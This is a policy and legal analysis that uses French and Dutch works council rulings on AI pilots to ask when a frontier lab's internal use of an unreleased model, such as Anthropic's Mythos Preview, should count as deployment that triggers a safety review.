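# Where internal testing of AI systems ends and deployment begins: tests from works council law applied to frontier AI labs

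## Works councils, pilots and the internal use of AI models

Labour law in much of Europe requires an employer to involve its staff before it introduces a new technology. The staff act through a works council, a body elected by employees that the employer must inform, consult or reach agreement with on certain decisions. An employer may prefer to start with a pilot, a limited trial with real users, and involve the works council later. If the council objects, the employer can reply that it is only testing the tool and has not introduced it yet. Courts have therefore had to identify the point of implementation, from which they treat a tool as introduced and expect the employer to have already involved the council.

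Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, can give the same answer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release to people outside the company. Suppose a rule requires a lab to assess a model's risks and safeguards before "deployment". If the lab's engineers already work with the model every day, has the lab deployed it, or is it only testing it?

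Works council law protects employees whose jobs a tool may change, while safety review rules address harm that could reach anyone. Both attach a duty to a word such as "introduction" or "deployment", and the organisation that owes the duty also chooses what to call its own activity.

### Information, consultation and consent

*Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) sets minimum rights to information and consultation for employees across the EU. Member states choose whether to apply it to undertakings with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. Article 2 defines information as the employer giving employees' representatives data so that they can learn about a subject and examine it. It defines consultation as dialogue and an exchange of views, which under Article 4 extends to decisions likely to change substantially how people work. The representatives may give an opinion, meet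 the employer and get a reply with reasons. The talks should aim at agreement, but an employer that has listened and replied may still decide against the opinion.

Some countries also give works councils a stronger right, consent, which means the employer may not act without the council's agreement or a ruling that replaces it. This is codetermination in the strict sense, though people also use the word loosely for every kind of participation. The difference matters here because most of the court decisions on pilots concern only the right to be heard.

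In France the works council is the comité social et économique, or CSE. A company must have one once it has employed at least 11 people for twelve months in a row, according to the labour ministry's guide, DGT's *117 questions réponses sur CSE* (2020). From 50 employees upward, the employer must also ask for the CSE's opinion on new technology. That opinion is not binding, but the employer may not implement the project while the consultation runs, according to a law firm's note, Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). The Paris Court of Appeal enforced this rule in May 2026 by suspending a media company's AI tools until the company had completed the procedure. Under French Business Law's *Article L2312-38 of the French Labour Code*, the employer need only inform the CSE before introducing automated personnel management,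 but must both inform and consult it before any decision to use techniques that monitor employees.

Dutch law puts all three rights in one statute. Every undertaking with at least 50 employees must set up a works council, as Sdu's *Essentials of the Dutch Works Council Act* notes. The *Works Councils Act*, in the English text from the country's Social and Economic Council (SER), sets out the council's powers. Article 31 entitles the council to the information it reasonably needs. Article 25 entitles it to advise on the introduction or alteration of "an important technological provision". An employer that decides against the advice must wait a month before carrying out its decision, during which the council can appeal to a specialised section of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The appeal succeeds only if the employer, weighing the interests involved, could not in fairness have reached the decision.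 The court can then order the employer to withdraw it. Article 27 requires the council's consent for, among other things, rules on monitoring the attendance, behaviour or performance of staff. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a local judge for permission instead. If the employer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council has a month to invoke the decision's invalidity.

Germany relies more heavily on consent. Where the works council has a right of codetermination, the employer "can only act if the works council agrees", according to *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for companies from Business Location Center. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The right covers technical monitoring devices, including software, and according to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an overview by the law firm Covington,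 it also covers AI tools capable of monitoring employees. German councils also have weaker rights, under which the employer must inform them about a planned AI system and consult them on its effects. Section 111 of the Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, requires companies with more than twenty employees to inform the council "in full and in good time" about changes that may substantially harm staff, and to consult it on them. These changes include entirely new work methods.

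### Why the moment matters

A works council's right to be heard is useful mainly if the council is heard before the employer introduces a tool, because a later opinion cannot change that decision. Once the tool is in place, the employer may have paid for licences, trained people and rearranged some of the work, and the council can do little more than comment. A council with a right of consent can still withhold its agreement at that stage. Covington notes that a German council can even ask a court to suspend an AI system already in operation until the parties have completed the process.

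Article 4 of the Directive requires the employer to give information at a time, and with content, that lets the representatives study the matter properly and prepare for consultation. The timing of the consultation must also be "appropriate". The article does not specify a number of days or make an exception for trials. The Dutch statute is more specific and requires the employer to ask for advice when that advice "can still significantly affect the decision to be taken".

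Different duties can also apply at different points in the same project. In France, an employer must inform the CSE about automated personnel management before introducing it, but must consult the CSE on monitoring before making the decision, which may come months earlier. In Covington's table of German rights, the employer must provide information on a planned AI system at the planning stage, before settling how to implement it, and needs agreement on a monitoring tool before "productive use". An employer that starts a pilot without telling anyone may therefore have missed the earlier deadline but can still argue that it has not missed the later one.

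Employers have some reason to consult the council only after a trial, because before one there may be little to discuss beyond the vendor's description of the product. A trial shows how often the tool errs and whose work it changes, and a council that gives its opinion without those facts may give a poor one. Loyens & Loeff's *When does the WC have the right to give its advice?* treats the timing under Dutch law as a matter of balance, but holds that the employer should ask as early as possible so that the council can take part in considering alternatives. Dutch law also eases the problem a little by requiring the employer to tell the council, at least twice a year, which decisions of this kind it is considering, and to agree with the council when and how it will take part.

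Consultation also has a time limit. In France, unless an agreement sets other limits, the CSE has one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert. French Business Law's *Article R2312-6 of the French Labour Code* allows three months where experts report in a consultation that runs at both company and establishment level. If the CSE has given no opinion by then, the law treats it as having been consulted and having given a negative opinion, and the employer may go ahead. A delay of this length is modest for a tool that a company means to keep for years but long for a two-week trial, which is a large part of why employers would rather the duty did not apply to trials.

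### Internal use at a frontier lab

Internal use, which many papers call internal deployment, is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, before or without release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words and distinguishes internal deployment from development, in which people build tools that are "not yet operational". That is the right boundary to look for, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether a model on trial with a few hundred engineers is operational.

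Not everyone accepts the word "exclusively" in the usual definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead counts any model that a lab deploys in-house for privileged tasks, because the usual definition may leave out important cases. Delaney and colleagues likewise include released models whose in-house versions have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The narrower definition is enough for deciding when a first review is due, because the difficult period is the one before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that exclusive access can be temporary or permanent. A review that waits for release would therefore never happen for a model that the lab keeps in-house permanently.

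The people who use an unreleased model are mostly the lab's researchers and engineers, and their version often differs from the product customers later get. Labs keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Internal users may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, and the model may have access to private code or permission to launch training runs. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues could find no public evidence of what labs let their internal systems access, but some is now available, at least for one model.

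That model is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and its use inside the company goes beyond the few people typing questions into a chat window that "only testing" might suggest. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy internal use for coding and generating data, and wide use across research, model training, security and the safeguards on released products. Some of this work involves frequent human interaction and some does not. The model often carries out tasks with many steps as an autonomous agent, and it can use the company's computing resources, though it has no permission to manage access controls. By Anthropic's account, it is highly capable, if not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days.

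Anthropic reported in the system card, the document describing the model's abilities and risks, that staff got a first early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and released it only to a few partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Delaney and colleagues therefore put the period of internal availability at no less than six weeks, and a review that began at the announcement would have missed all of it. A French consultation that opened on 24 February would have run until 24 March, or with an expert until 24 April, more than two weeks after the announcement.

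The *Alignment Risk Update* lists "pilot internal usage" among the evidence for Anthropic's judgement of how the model behaves, alongside its audits and its monitoring of training. This puts the lab in a position very close to the employer's. Using such evidence is sensible up to a point, because some faults show up only in real work, and a review that had to finish before anyone used the model would lack that evidence. But the same weeks of use also produced code, data and research that the company wanted. Because the activity was both a test and work, a rule that depends on which label the developer chooses will not settle much. California, New York and the EU have all written rules that touch on internal use, in differing terms, but under most readings they leave open when a review must happen.

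### Three candidate tests

What a rule needs is a trigger, a fact or event that makes the review compulsory whatever anyone calls the exercise. The labour cases suggest three:

- Actual use by staff: implementation has begun once employees use the tool in their ordinary work.
- Reliance in decisions: it has begun once people base decisions on what the tool produces.
- Reversibility: it has begun once the organisation can no longer stop and go back to where it was.

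The test of use is the most familiar of these because a court in Nanterre applied it to a pilot of AI tools in February 2025. The court did so in an interim order, a fast ruling that can suspend a tool without finally deciding the dispute. The list draws on several legal systems, and no single court has set out all of it. Some of the decisions behind it concern consultation and others consent, so a test for when a French employer must ask its works council for an opinion may not determine when a German employer needs its works council's agreement.

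The tests can also give different results on the same facts. If a lab's engineers write code with a new model every day, the lab immediately meets the test of use. But it could perhaps still switch the model off the same day, so it might claim that deployment has not begun under the test of reversibility. It is less clear that it could also remove the code written with the model.

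## Use by staff under working conditions

The test of use comes from a few French disputes in which an employer gave staff AI tools without waiting for the CSE's opinion. In each, the CSE had a right to be consulted but could not veto the tools, so the most it could win was a suspension until it had given its opinion.

### The Nanterre order of February 2025

In January 2024 the insurer MetLife Europe told its works council (CSE) that it planned to deploy several AI applications. The CSE repeatedly asked for a consultation, but management thought it only had to inform the CSE. On 17 June the CSE asked an interim judge to order a consultation and suspend the tools. Management opened a consultation on 26 September. On 19 November the CSE went back to court because the company had put the tools into service without waiting for the CSE's opinion. The law firm CMS gives these dates in its note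 on the case, *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*.

The company's main defence was that it was still testing the tools and had not yet deployed them. It also argued that the consultation was over, according to an article by Maïté Ollivier, a partner at CMS, on the legal site Lexplicite. The CSE had two months for the consultation because it had called in an expert. The company said that this period had ended with a negative opinion, which left no consultation for the judge to protect. The judge replied that the consultation was still open on the day the CSE applied. If the two months began on 26 September, the CSE had gone back to court a week before they ended.

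On the main defence, the judge found that the pilot had lasted several months and that all the staff concerned had used the tools, at least in part. According to Ogletree Deakins, an American law firm, management had opened Finovox, which detects forged documents, to everyone who reported to the chief operating officer, and had trained the whole communications department on Synthesia, which generates videos. The judge held that this was more than an experiment needed to get a project ready for presentation, and was a first implementation ("une première mise en œuvre") of the tools on which the CSE was due to give its opinion.

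The timetable probably also hurt the company's case. An experiment meant to prepare a project for presentation should end once the company has presented the project, and MetLife had opened the consultation in September.

The judge suspended the tools until the end of the consultation and awarded the CSE €5,000 of the €10,000 it had requested as an advance on damages. The CSE had also asked for a penalty of €50,000 per day for each breach of the suspension, and the judge set it at €1,000. Ogletree Deakins reports that the penalty could run for ninety days and Lexplicite reports 900, so one continuing breach could cost at most either €90,000 or €900,000. Lexplicite also gives the docket number as 24/01057, whereas the other commentaries and an online copy of the order's heading, Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025), have 24/01457. The 900 may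 be a second misprint, but only the text of the judge's orders could settle it.

Lawyers also read the decision in different ways. Ollivier thinks that the number of employees mattered a great deal to the judge. The law professor Grégoire Loiseau, in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, emphasizes that some of the tools had been running for months, so the project had gone beyond a preliminary experiment. UGGC Avocats, another law firm, stresses in *Employers* (2025) that all the staff concerned took part, and thinks the order leaves open whether a very limited test needs a consultation. MetLife's pilot involved many employees and lasted for months, so the case does not show whether either factor alone would have been enough.

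The judge found that staff had used the tools, but the facts that Ogletree Deakins reports are about access and training, and none of these commentaries gives figures for how often anyone opened the software. The judge seems to have inferred use from the fact that the company gave whole departments the tools and taught people to work with them. This is a practical way to decide such a case, because an employer can argue at length about how much people used a tool but can hardly deny having given them accounts.

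### The Copilot 365 order of February 2026

A year later, on 10 February 2026, a judge in Paris reached the opposite result in a dispute over Copilot 365, a Microsoft chatbot that helps employees with some tasks (no. 25/57412). According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*, the employer was offering volunteers a four-month trial and had not yet decided to deploy the tool. The CSE tried to force a consultation by appointing an expert, arguing that the tool was a "projet important", a major change to health, safety or working conditions.

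The judge rejected this because the chatbot was on a four-month trial with volunteers, the employer had not decided to deploy it, and no effect on the work had been identified. The CSE had warned that staff might lose skills or jobs and that work might become more intense, but the judge considered these fears hypothetical. The chatbot was not meant for particular tasks or posts, and it did not change how the employer organised the work. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk.

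| | Nanterre, February 2025 | Paris, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Several applications, some aimed at one department | One general chatbot |
| Users | All the staff concerned, at least in part | Volunteers |
| Duration | Several months already | Four months, fixed in advance |
| Stage of the project | Consultation already open | No decision yet to deploy |
| Ground for consultation | Introduction of new applications | Major change to health, safety or working conditions |
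| Result | Suspension until the end of the consultation | No right to a consultation at this stage |

The Paris employer also ran training sessions, and the volunteers were presumably trying Copilot on their own work. Training and real work, which look important in the Nanterre case, are therefore not enough by themselves to turn a trial into an implementation. The clearest differences are that the Paris employer had limited the trial in advance and let people stay out of it. CMS makes the same distinction, citing the Nanterre order to say that a CSE could fairly demand a consultation if an experiment dragged on until the tool was an accomplished fact.

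CMS thinks either of the judge's two reasons would have been enough to defeat the CSE. If that is right, a short voluntary trial does not require consultation even where it visibly affects people's work. But the judge did not have to decide such a case, because the effect here was slight. It would be safer to read the order as covering only trials that are short, voluntary and slight in effect.

The judge's second reason was that no effect on the work had been identified, but one purpose of an expert's report is to identify such effects. A CSE that must show them first may never get the expert it needs to find them. Criticising an earlier Paris order on France Télévisions, Loiseau argues that a CSE need only show a foreseeable risk, but must do so before the expert starts, since otherwise it could open a consultation "blind" and look for the justification afterwards. He also points out that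 where part of the staff have used a tool for months, there has been time to notice its effects. This argument holds for a CSE whose members can talk to the users, but it is less convincing at the start of a trial, when there are few users.

The same difficulty is greater for a safety review. If a lab had to review a model only after someone had identified a danger, the review would come too late to serve one of its main purposes, which is to find dangers no one has identified yet.

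French law treats the introduction of new technology as a separate ground for consultation, but the Paris CSE did not rely on it. CMS thinks the result would have been the same, because a new technology requires consultation only if it has foreseeable effects on the work or the workers. Other judges have required less. In the France Télévisions case, the judge accepted potential effects that nobody could yet specify. A CSE that challenged the same Copilot trial on the new-technology ground might therefore have had a better chance, though the trial's short duration and use of volunteers would still have counted against it.

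CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* observes that judges have tended to side with CSEs on whether an employer must consult them about AI, but have been more divided on whether a CSE may appoint an expert. The Copilot dispute began with the appointment of an expert, so it is an imperfect counterexample to the Nanterre order. The law journal Bulletin Joly Travail (2026) lists a commentary on the case under a French title meaning that deploying Copilot 365 does not require consulting the CSE. The order is narrower than that title suggests, because this employer had not yet decided to deploy anything.

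### The Créteil order and the Paris appeal judgment

On 15 July 2025, between these two orders, a judge in Créteil, just outside Paris, decided a case (no. 25/00851) brought by the CSEs of Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, two subsidiaries of the trade magazine publisher Infopro Digital. The staff representatives gave their account in *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement on the website of the journalists' union SNJ. They said management had run working groups on generative AI for more than a year without involving them. They also said it had rolled out tools and urged journalists, sales staff and others to use the tools without any training.

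According to the representatives, management went further than MetLife and denied that generative AI was a new technology at all, or that it was likely to affect jobs or the organisation of work. The judge held that AI was beyond serious dispute a new technology, and that deploying it in the press was likely to affect working conditions. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* reports that the tools improved the style of articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. Trade magazine journalists spend much of their day on these tasks, so the judge had a much more definite effect on the work to consider than the Paris judge would have with Copilot.

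The CSEs had asked the judge to suspend both the tools and the working groups. The judge suspended the use of the tools until the consultation ended but let the working groups continue. An employer may therefore keep studying AI and planning for it with some of its staff while the consultation is pending, but it may not let people work with the tools. Of these rulings, this one separates preparation from use most clearly, and the distinction applies fairly easily to a lab. Researchers can plan how they would use a new model, and decide what to measure, before their colleagues have access to it.

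The order also carried a penalty of €1,000 for each day of infringement, and each CSE received €5,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. The order seems to have had limited practical effect. In SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), the staff representatives complain that management read it as narrowly as possible. Management switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and Digi, and did so only at the end of August, about six weeks after the order. The consultation started in late September. The representatives report that an expert firm spent two months on it and found that staff lacked information and training and that management had no view of how AI would affect their jobs. Both CSEs gave unfavourable opinions, but by 9 December management had announced that it was turning the two tools back on. The company had promised a training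 plan but refused a charter on AI and regular consultations during the rollout.

This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but the outcome is what one would expect from a right that can delay a tool but not block it.

The Paris Court of Appeal, the highest court in this group, ruled on 21 May 2026 (no. 25/13232). As Flichy Grangé describes the case, a specialist media company had set rules for tools such as ChatGPT in its IT policy and had put its own editorial assistant on the company intranet. The assistant could transcribe recordings, correct or rephrase texts and suggest headlines. The court read "new technology" broadly, to include any technology new to the company, even if the rest of the industry already uses it. It also rejected an argument that many employers could make, that some employees had already been using AI tools on their own initiative. The company had to consult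 the CSE before putting the assistant on the intranet, because the assistant was likely to change people's working conditions and the nature and amount of their tasks.

This was very probably the appeal from Créteil, though Flichy Grangé does not name the company or the court below. Appeals from Créteil go to the Paris Court of Appeal, and both cases involve a specialist publisher, ChatGPT, a set of editorial functions and a dispute over whether AI counts as new technology. The docket number shows that the case reached the appeal court in 2025. The timing of the consultation fits less well, because the court suspended the tools until the consultation ended, whereas at Infopro Digital the CSEs had given their opinions months earlier. That would make sense if the appeal judges were reviewing the situation as it stood in July 2025.

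If the two rulings belong to the same dispute, they prove less than if two separate employers had lost on the same point, because two courts took the same view of one set of facts.

### The authority of these rulings

The Nanterre, Paris and Créteil decisions are interim orders by first-instance judges, and other courts are free to disagree with them. The May 2026 judgment carries more weight because it comes from an appeal court, but if it is the appeal from Créteil, it was also made in interim proceedings.

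The most relevant ruling is *Arrêt n° 1222 F-B* (2024) from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for labour disputes. In that case, which did not involve AI, a home-care group had reorganised a meal delivery service without consulting its CSE. The court held that skipping a compulsory consultation causes a "manifestly unlawful disturbance", which is the condition for an interim judge to step in. It also held that the judge may then suspend the project until the employer has consulted the CSE, and that this is an appropriate remedy under Directive 2002/14/EC. The Nanterre judge used the same ground about eleven weeks later.

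The Cour de cassation's ruling supports the remedy in the AI cases but not the line between a test and an implementation, because it concerned a reorganisation rather than a trial. The court also saw no need for consultation when the same group changed some of its office software, since the two programs had the same functions and the change did not affect working conditions. Flichy Grangé's note of July 2026, the most recent of these commentaries, cites no Cour de cassation ruling on an AI pilot. For now, the test of use depends on a few interim decisions that mostly agree.

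### Factors that show actual use

An outsider could check most of the facts that mattered in these cases without knowing what the employer intended. This makes those facts good candidates for tests in a safety rule, although each would need some adjustment.

The number of users is the easiest to check, but it means little without the number of people the tool is meant for. The Nanterre judge looked at "the staff concerned" rather than the whole company. If everyone in a small communications department has trained on a video tool, the company has introduced the tool in that department. This prevents an employer from using a large headcount to make a complete rollout look partial. However, the employer can still dispute who belongs to the group concerned, and that definition determines the ratio. A frontier lab could say that a model is ultimately meant for millions of customers, so a few hundred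 engineers are a tiny sample. Or it could acknowledge that those engineers are everyone who will ever use the in-house version. The French approach favours the second description because it counts the people in the organisation who are supposed to work with the tool.

The kind of task matters as well. Ollivier reads the Nanterre order as resting partly on use in real conditions, and thinks an employer still needs no consultation to compare several AI systems and find the one that suits it best. For a lab, the nearest equivalent is to run a new model on prepared test problems and discard the answers. An engineer who asks the model to fix a fault in the company's own software and keeps the result is using it for ordinary work, even if someone is also recording how well the model did. But the Paris volunteers had probably used Copilot for ordinary work too, and the judge did not object, so real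 tasks seem more like a necessary condition for deployment than a sufficient one.

Voluntary use is harder to establish than it sounds. The Paris judge gave weight to it, while the appeal court gave none to the fact that some employees had started using AI unprompted. These positions are compatible because the Paris employer had invited staff into a trial with an end date, while the company in the appeal case used staff habits to excuse a tool it had since made available to everyone. Voluntary use can also become compulsory. In SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026), the staff representatives report that AI use at the publisher went from optional to obligatory, and that in May 2026 management cited "very conclusive" tests when it announced plans to cut all 19 permanent sub-editor posts and create five new ones that involve working with AI. This is again the representatives' account, but it explains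 why a CSE might want a hearing while a tool is still optional.

Whether staff use a tool voluntarily matters much less in a safety review than in labour law, where it matters because staff can avoid the tool's effects by declining to use it. If a model writes insecure code or misuses its access to the company's systems, it may harm people outside the company, whether or not the engineer chose to use it.

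Duration is easy to measure but gives no clear threshold. "Several months" was too long at MetLife and four months was acceptable in Paris, so the two periods may have been similar in length. The Paris trial had an end date, and the employer still had a decision to make when it arrived. Copying the number of months into a safety rule would be a mistake. Anthropic's six weeks of internal use before it announced Mythos Preview would fit well within the four months accepted in Paris, but that case concerned a chatbot that had little effect on anyone's job, so it provides little evidence of how long a lab can safely wait.

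## Whether the decision has been taken and can be undone

An end date is weak evidence that a trial is provisional if the employer has already decided what will happen afterwards. Some judges have therefore looked at the employer's commitment to a tool instead of the number of people using it. On this approach, an undecided company could run quite a large trial without consulting its works council, but once it had committed to the tool, it would need to consult before even a small one.

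### A trial that carries out a decision

The clearest French example is a Paris interim order of 16 January 2024 (no. 23/57300), made a year before the MetLife order. According to Lexplicite, a company planned to introduce a new system for measuring its employees' "engagement" and was temporarily trying out a platform for it. The platform recorded the time employees actually spent on each task, which the company could compare with a standard time entered beforehand. The company had not consulted its CSE, which asked the judge to suspend the platform until the company did so.

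The judge agreed with employers that a company need not consult its CSE before it starts a preliminary study, but said it must do so before it takes a definitive measure on monitoring employees' work. The judge then distinguished trials that help a company make a decision from trials that are part of carrying out a decision it has already made. Only the second kind requires consultation. This company had already decided to introduce a new system, so it should have consulted the CSE before the trial.

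This reasoning does not depend on the number of users, at least in Lexplicite's account. MetLife would probably have lost on this test too, because it had told its CSE that it planned to deploy the tools. The employer in the Copilot case won partly because it had not yet decided anything.

According to Lexplicite, the company in the 2024 case had decided to introduce a new system, and it may still have been free to reject this platform and choose another. If so, the order is strict. Under it, a firm that has decided to buy an AI assistant and tries three to see which is best would already be carrying out a decision. Yet Ollivier, the article's author, would let a company compare several AI systems without consulting anybody. The two positions are compatible only if the company is also finding out whether it needs such a system at all. An employer that has decided to adopt a system, but not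 which one, would be safer consulting.

The kind of tool may also have influenced the order. Employers must consult on monitoring before they decide, so the judge had to ask when the employer had decided. Ollivier nonetheless sees the same distinction in the Nanterre order, where the judge did not treat the tools as a means of monitoring. He advises employers to settle the purpose of any AI trial before it begins.

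The weakness of this test is that a decision is hard to prove. An outsider can count user accounts more easily than find out what management has decided to do, and an employer that knows the test can leave the final approval unsigned until the trial is over.

### How definite a plan must be

The Cour de cassation's case law makes that tactic harder. Management must consult once its intention is definite enough to affect the company, even if it has not yet worked out concrete measures. For example, an employer that has decided to automate part of its customer service cannot delay consulting the CSE just because it has not chosen the software or the start date.

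If a project proceeds through several decisions, the employer must consult the CSE on each. Lexplicite traces this rule to a ruling of 7 February 1996 (no. 93-18.756) and considers the Nanterre order consistent with it. Under this rule, the employer cannot leave all consultation to the last stage or treat an opinion on a small pilot as covering the later decisions.

This is useful for a frontier lab because it makes several decisions about a model, not just one. When Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, it had decided to let them work with the model, whether or not it had decided to release it. A rule like the French one would treat staff access as a separate decision and require another review when the lab took the next step.

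In a ruling of 27 June 2012 (no. 10-26.248), the Cour de cassation accepted that a temporary measure may be too minor to need consultation. A short duration is one reason to think a measure is minor, but a short measure can still be serious. For example, two weeks of timing every task that employees perform could be enough for an employer to decide who keeps their job.

On 8 July 2026, the Cour de cassation (2026) considered how vague a plan can be before the CSE has nothing to examine, in a case unrelated to AI. Konbini, a company that makes online videos, wanted to reduce its staff by 7% and dismiss nine people, eight of them in the newsroom, which would lose a quarter of its journalists. At a meeting in October 2024, the CSE voted to appoint an expert, arguing that this was a major project affecting health, safety or working conditions. Konbini asked a court to annul the vote and won.

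The judge in Paris had found that the plan was still only a sketch ("esquisse") on the day of the vote. Management had described the reduction briefly and then talked mainly about the dismissals. It had apparently not decided exactly which posts to cut, and it had not planned a new organisation for the newsroom. In its resolution, the CSE raised questions about future working conditions but identified nothing specific for an expert to study. All its evidence that the remaining journalists might be overworked dated from after the vote. The Cour de cassation held that the judge was entitled to conclude from this that no major project yet existed.

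The CSE had a respectable argument that if a quarter of the journalists leave, the rest will foreseeably have more to do, and that it should not matter whether management has thought about it. By rejecting this, the court gave employers a reason not to examine the consequences of a plan, since a plan without stated consequences is easier to call a sketch. The CSE also lost time, because the court held that the dispute over the expert had not suspended the consultation period for the dismissals. The CSE therefore legally counted as having been consulted by 22 November 2024, almost four months before the first judgment. That part of the ruling concerns the procedure for dismissing fewer than ten people, which gives no right to an expert.

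Konbini does not overturn the rule on definite intentions, because it concerns the right to appoint an expert on a major project, and the company did consult the CSE on the dismissals themselves. It also gives little help to an employer running a pilot. The company had not yet worked out how the newsroom would operate. In a pilot, people are already working with the tool, so the trial is definite even though plans for the later rollout may still be rough.

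### Dutch law on pilots

Dutch employers sometimes argue that they need not involve the works council in a pilot because they can reverse it. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the council has a right to advise, under Article 25 of the Works Councils Act, or a right of consent, under Article 27. The union VHP2 explains in a syllabus for works councils that Article 27 covers every *intended* decision to adopt, change or withdraw one of the staff schemes it lists. Article 25 also applies before the employer decides. The dispute is therefore over whether a plan to start a pilot is already an intended decision.

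The same tool may fall under both articles. The training organisation SBI Formaat's *Het wantrouwen van werkgevers* (2021) quotes the monitoring clause of Article 27, which covers provisions "aimed at or suitable for" observing staff. The words "suitable for" mean that an employer cannot avoid the article by saying it never meant to monitor anyone. A platform like the one in the Paris case, which compares each person's time with a standard, would very likely need the council's consent in the Netherlands, whereas the French CSE could only give an opinion.

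Paul Flentge, who trains and advises works councils for SBI Formaat, argued in two articles that employers are wrong to leave the council out of pilots. Flentge (2015), in *We doen alleen maar even een proef*, describes an accountancy firm whose director planned to test new roles for its branch managers and senior advisers. The director told the council that this was a pilot, not a reorganisation, and that a request for advice might come later if broader decisions followed. Flentge replies that a pilot is an intended decision that is temporary. Somebody still decides to start it, and whether the employer must seek the council's advice or consent depends on the pilot's subject.

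The companion article, OR Rendement's *Even ongevraagd testen mag niet* (2015), gives a more precise test. The council can claim its rights if the pilot's effects are hard or impossible to reverse, or if the pilot directly affects employees. Flentge relies on two rulings of the Enterprise Chamber, the section of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears works councils' appeals under Article 26. In one, the Chamber held that being temporary is not enough to excuse an employer from asking for advice. In the other, from 2009, it held that a pilot can require advice even if the employer takes no irreversible decisions.

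Flentge names neither case. The 2009 ruling may be one of 13 May that year on UWV, the agency that administers employee benefits. *Structuur van de uitvoering werk en inkomen (SUWI)* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2009), the government's letter to parliament about that ruling, describes a dispute over introducing new procedures for disability benefit claimants. UWV had been reorganising since 2007. If this is the case Flentge means, the pilot was part of a programme already well under way, much like the trial in the Paris order. This report relies on Flentge's summary for both holdings.

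Another adviser, Roescher (2017), writes in *Uw invloed op arbobeleid* that a council has a right of consent over a pilot only if the pilot has lasting effects on staff *and* is hard to reverse. For Flentge, either a direct effect or an effect that is hard to reverse is enough. If an employer changed a team's shifts for three weeks and then returned to the old roster, Flentge would involve the council and Roescher apparently would not.

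The disagreement may come partly from the difference between advice and consent. Roescher is writing about Article 27, which covers schemes that an employer applies repeatedly, to all staff or to particular groups. A single short trial may not amount to a scheme. Flentge treats advice and consent together. Both write for works councils, so Roescher's narrower reading does not come from representing an employer.

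Having only a few participants in a test may not exempt a Dutch employer from asking its works council for advice. OR Rendement (2023) says that an employer must usually ask for advice on a reorganisation even if it affects only a small group of employees.

### When advice still has influence

The Enterprise Chamber has more often ruled on whether an employer committed itself too early, in disputes about sales, relocations and pension contracts. These cases show what the Chamber requires before it accepts that a decision is still open, but they do not confirm Flentge's rule on pilots. Vestering (2022) reviews the Chamber's rulings from July 2020 to July 2022 in *De stand van de medezeggenschap*.

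An employer may choose to carry out a project in phases, but this must not make the council's participation less effective. It can agree with the council beforehand when it will provide information and ask for advice, or it can ask for advice at several important steps. De Clercq's *OR en gefaseerde besluitvorming* notes that the Act has no special rule for decisions in phases, and each partial decision may require advice by itself. This is close to the French rule on staged decisions. A Dutch employer may therefore be able to run a pilot first and ask for advice on the rollout later, if the pilot does not require advice and the later advice can still affect the rollout.

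An employer can lose that openness and then regain it, as the pension fund BPF AVH did. The fund signed a contract to transfer its pensions to another provider before consulting its internal body with a right to advise. In November 2020 the Chamber applied the same standards as it does to works councils and found the decision manifestly unreasonable. The fund then added a clause that let it propose changes to the contract if the advice gave it reason to, and let either party end the contract if they could not agree on those changes. In December the Chamber accepted that this left enough room for the advice to influence the decision.

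Between the two rulings, the fund had gained a usable way out, though the transfer had become no less likely on the merits. The earlier *Uniface* ruling of 10 October 2017, about the sale of a company, raised the same problem of how much a seller may agree with a buyer before the works council has given its advice. The council won, and Boelhouwer and Visser (2017), in *De Unifacebeschikking en de gevolgen voor het signing protocol*, thought the ruling could change the usual course of such deals because it required more room for the council's role.

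An employer can reopen a decision even after announcing it. Assa Abloy, a lock manufacturer, announced that it would move its Dutch research and development department as part of a concentration in Sweden, but withdrew the decision when the works council objected that it should have been consulted first. After asking for the council's advice, the company made the decision again, with some changes in response to the council's objections. In 2021 the Chamber held that the council had been able to exert real influence on the second decision, even though it was largely the same as the first.

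Vestering reports that a council can also argue on appeal, as a separate complaint, that the employer asked for advice too late because it had already taken the decision or committed itself to it, even if the council left this out of its advice. In *Abeos Agri* (2020), the Chamber held that a council can bring a case before there is any decision if the employer makes clear that it will not ask for advice, because waiting would only cause delay. A council whose employer insists that "it's only a pilot" should therefore be able to sue without waiting for the rollout. According to the law firm De Clercq (2012), the Chamber can also take interim measures.

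In practice councils seldom get that far. The Chamber received 31 petitions about advice in 2020 and gave only six rulings on them. In 2021 it received 24 and gave eight. Councils won one case in each year. Vestering thinks most of the withdrawn cases were settled. The small number of rulings may also help explain why good authority on pilots is hard to find.

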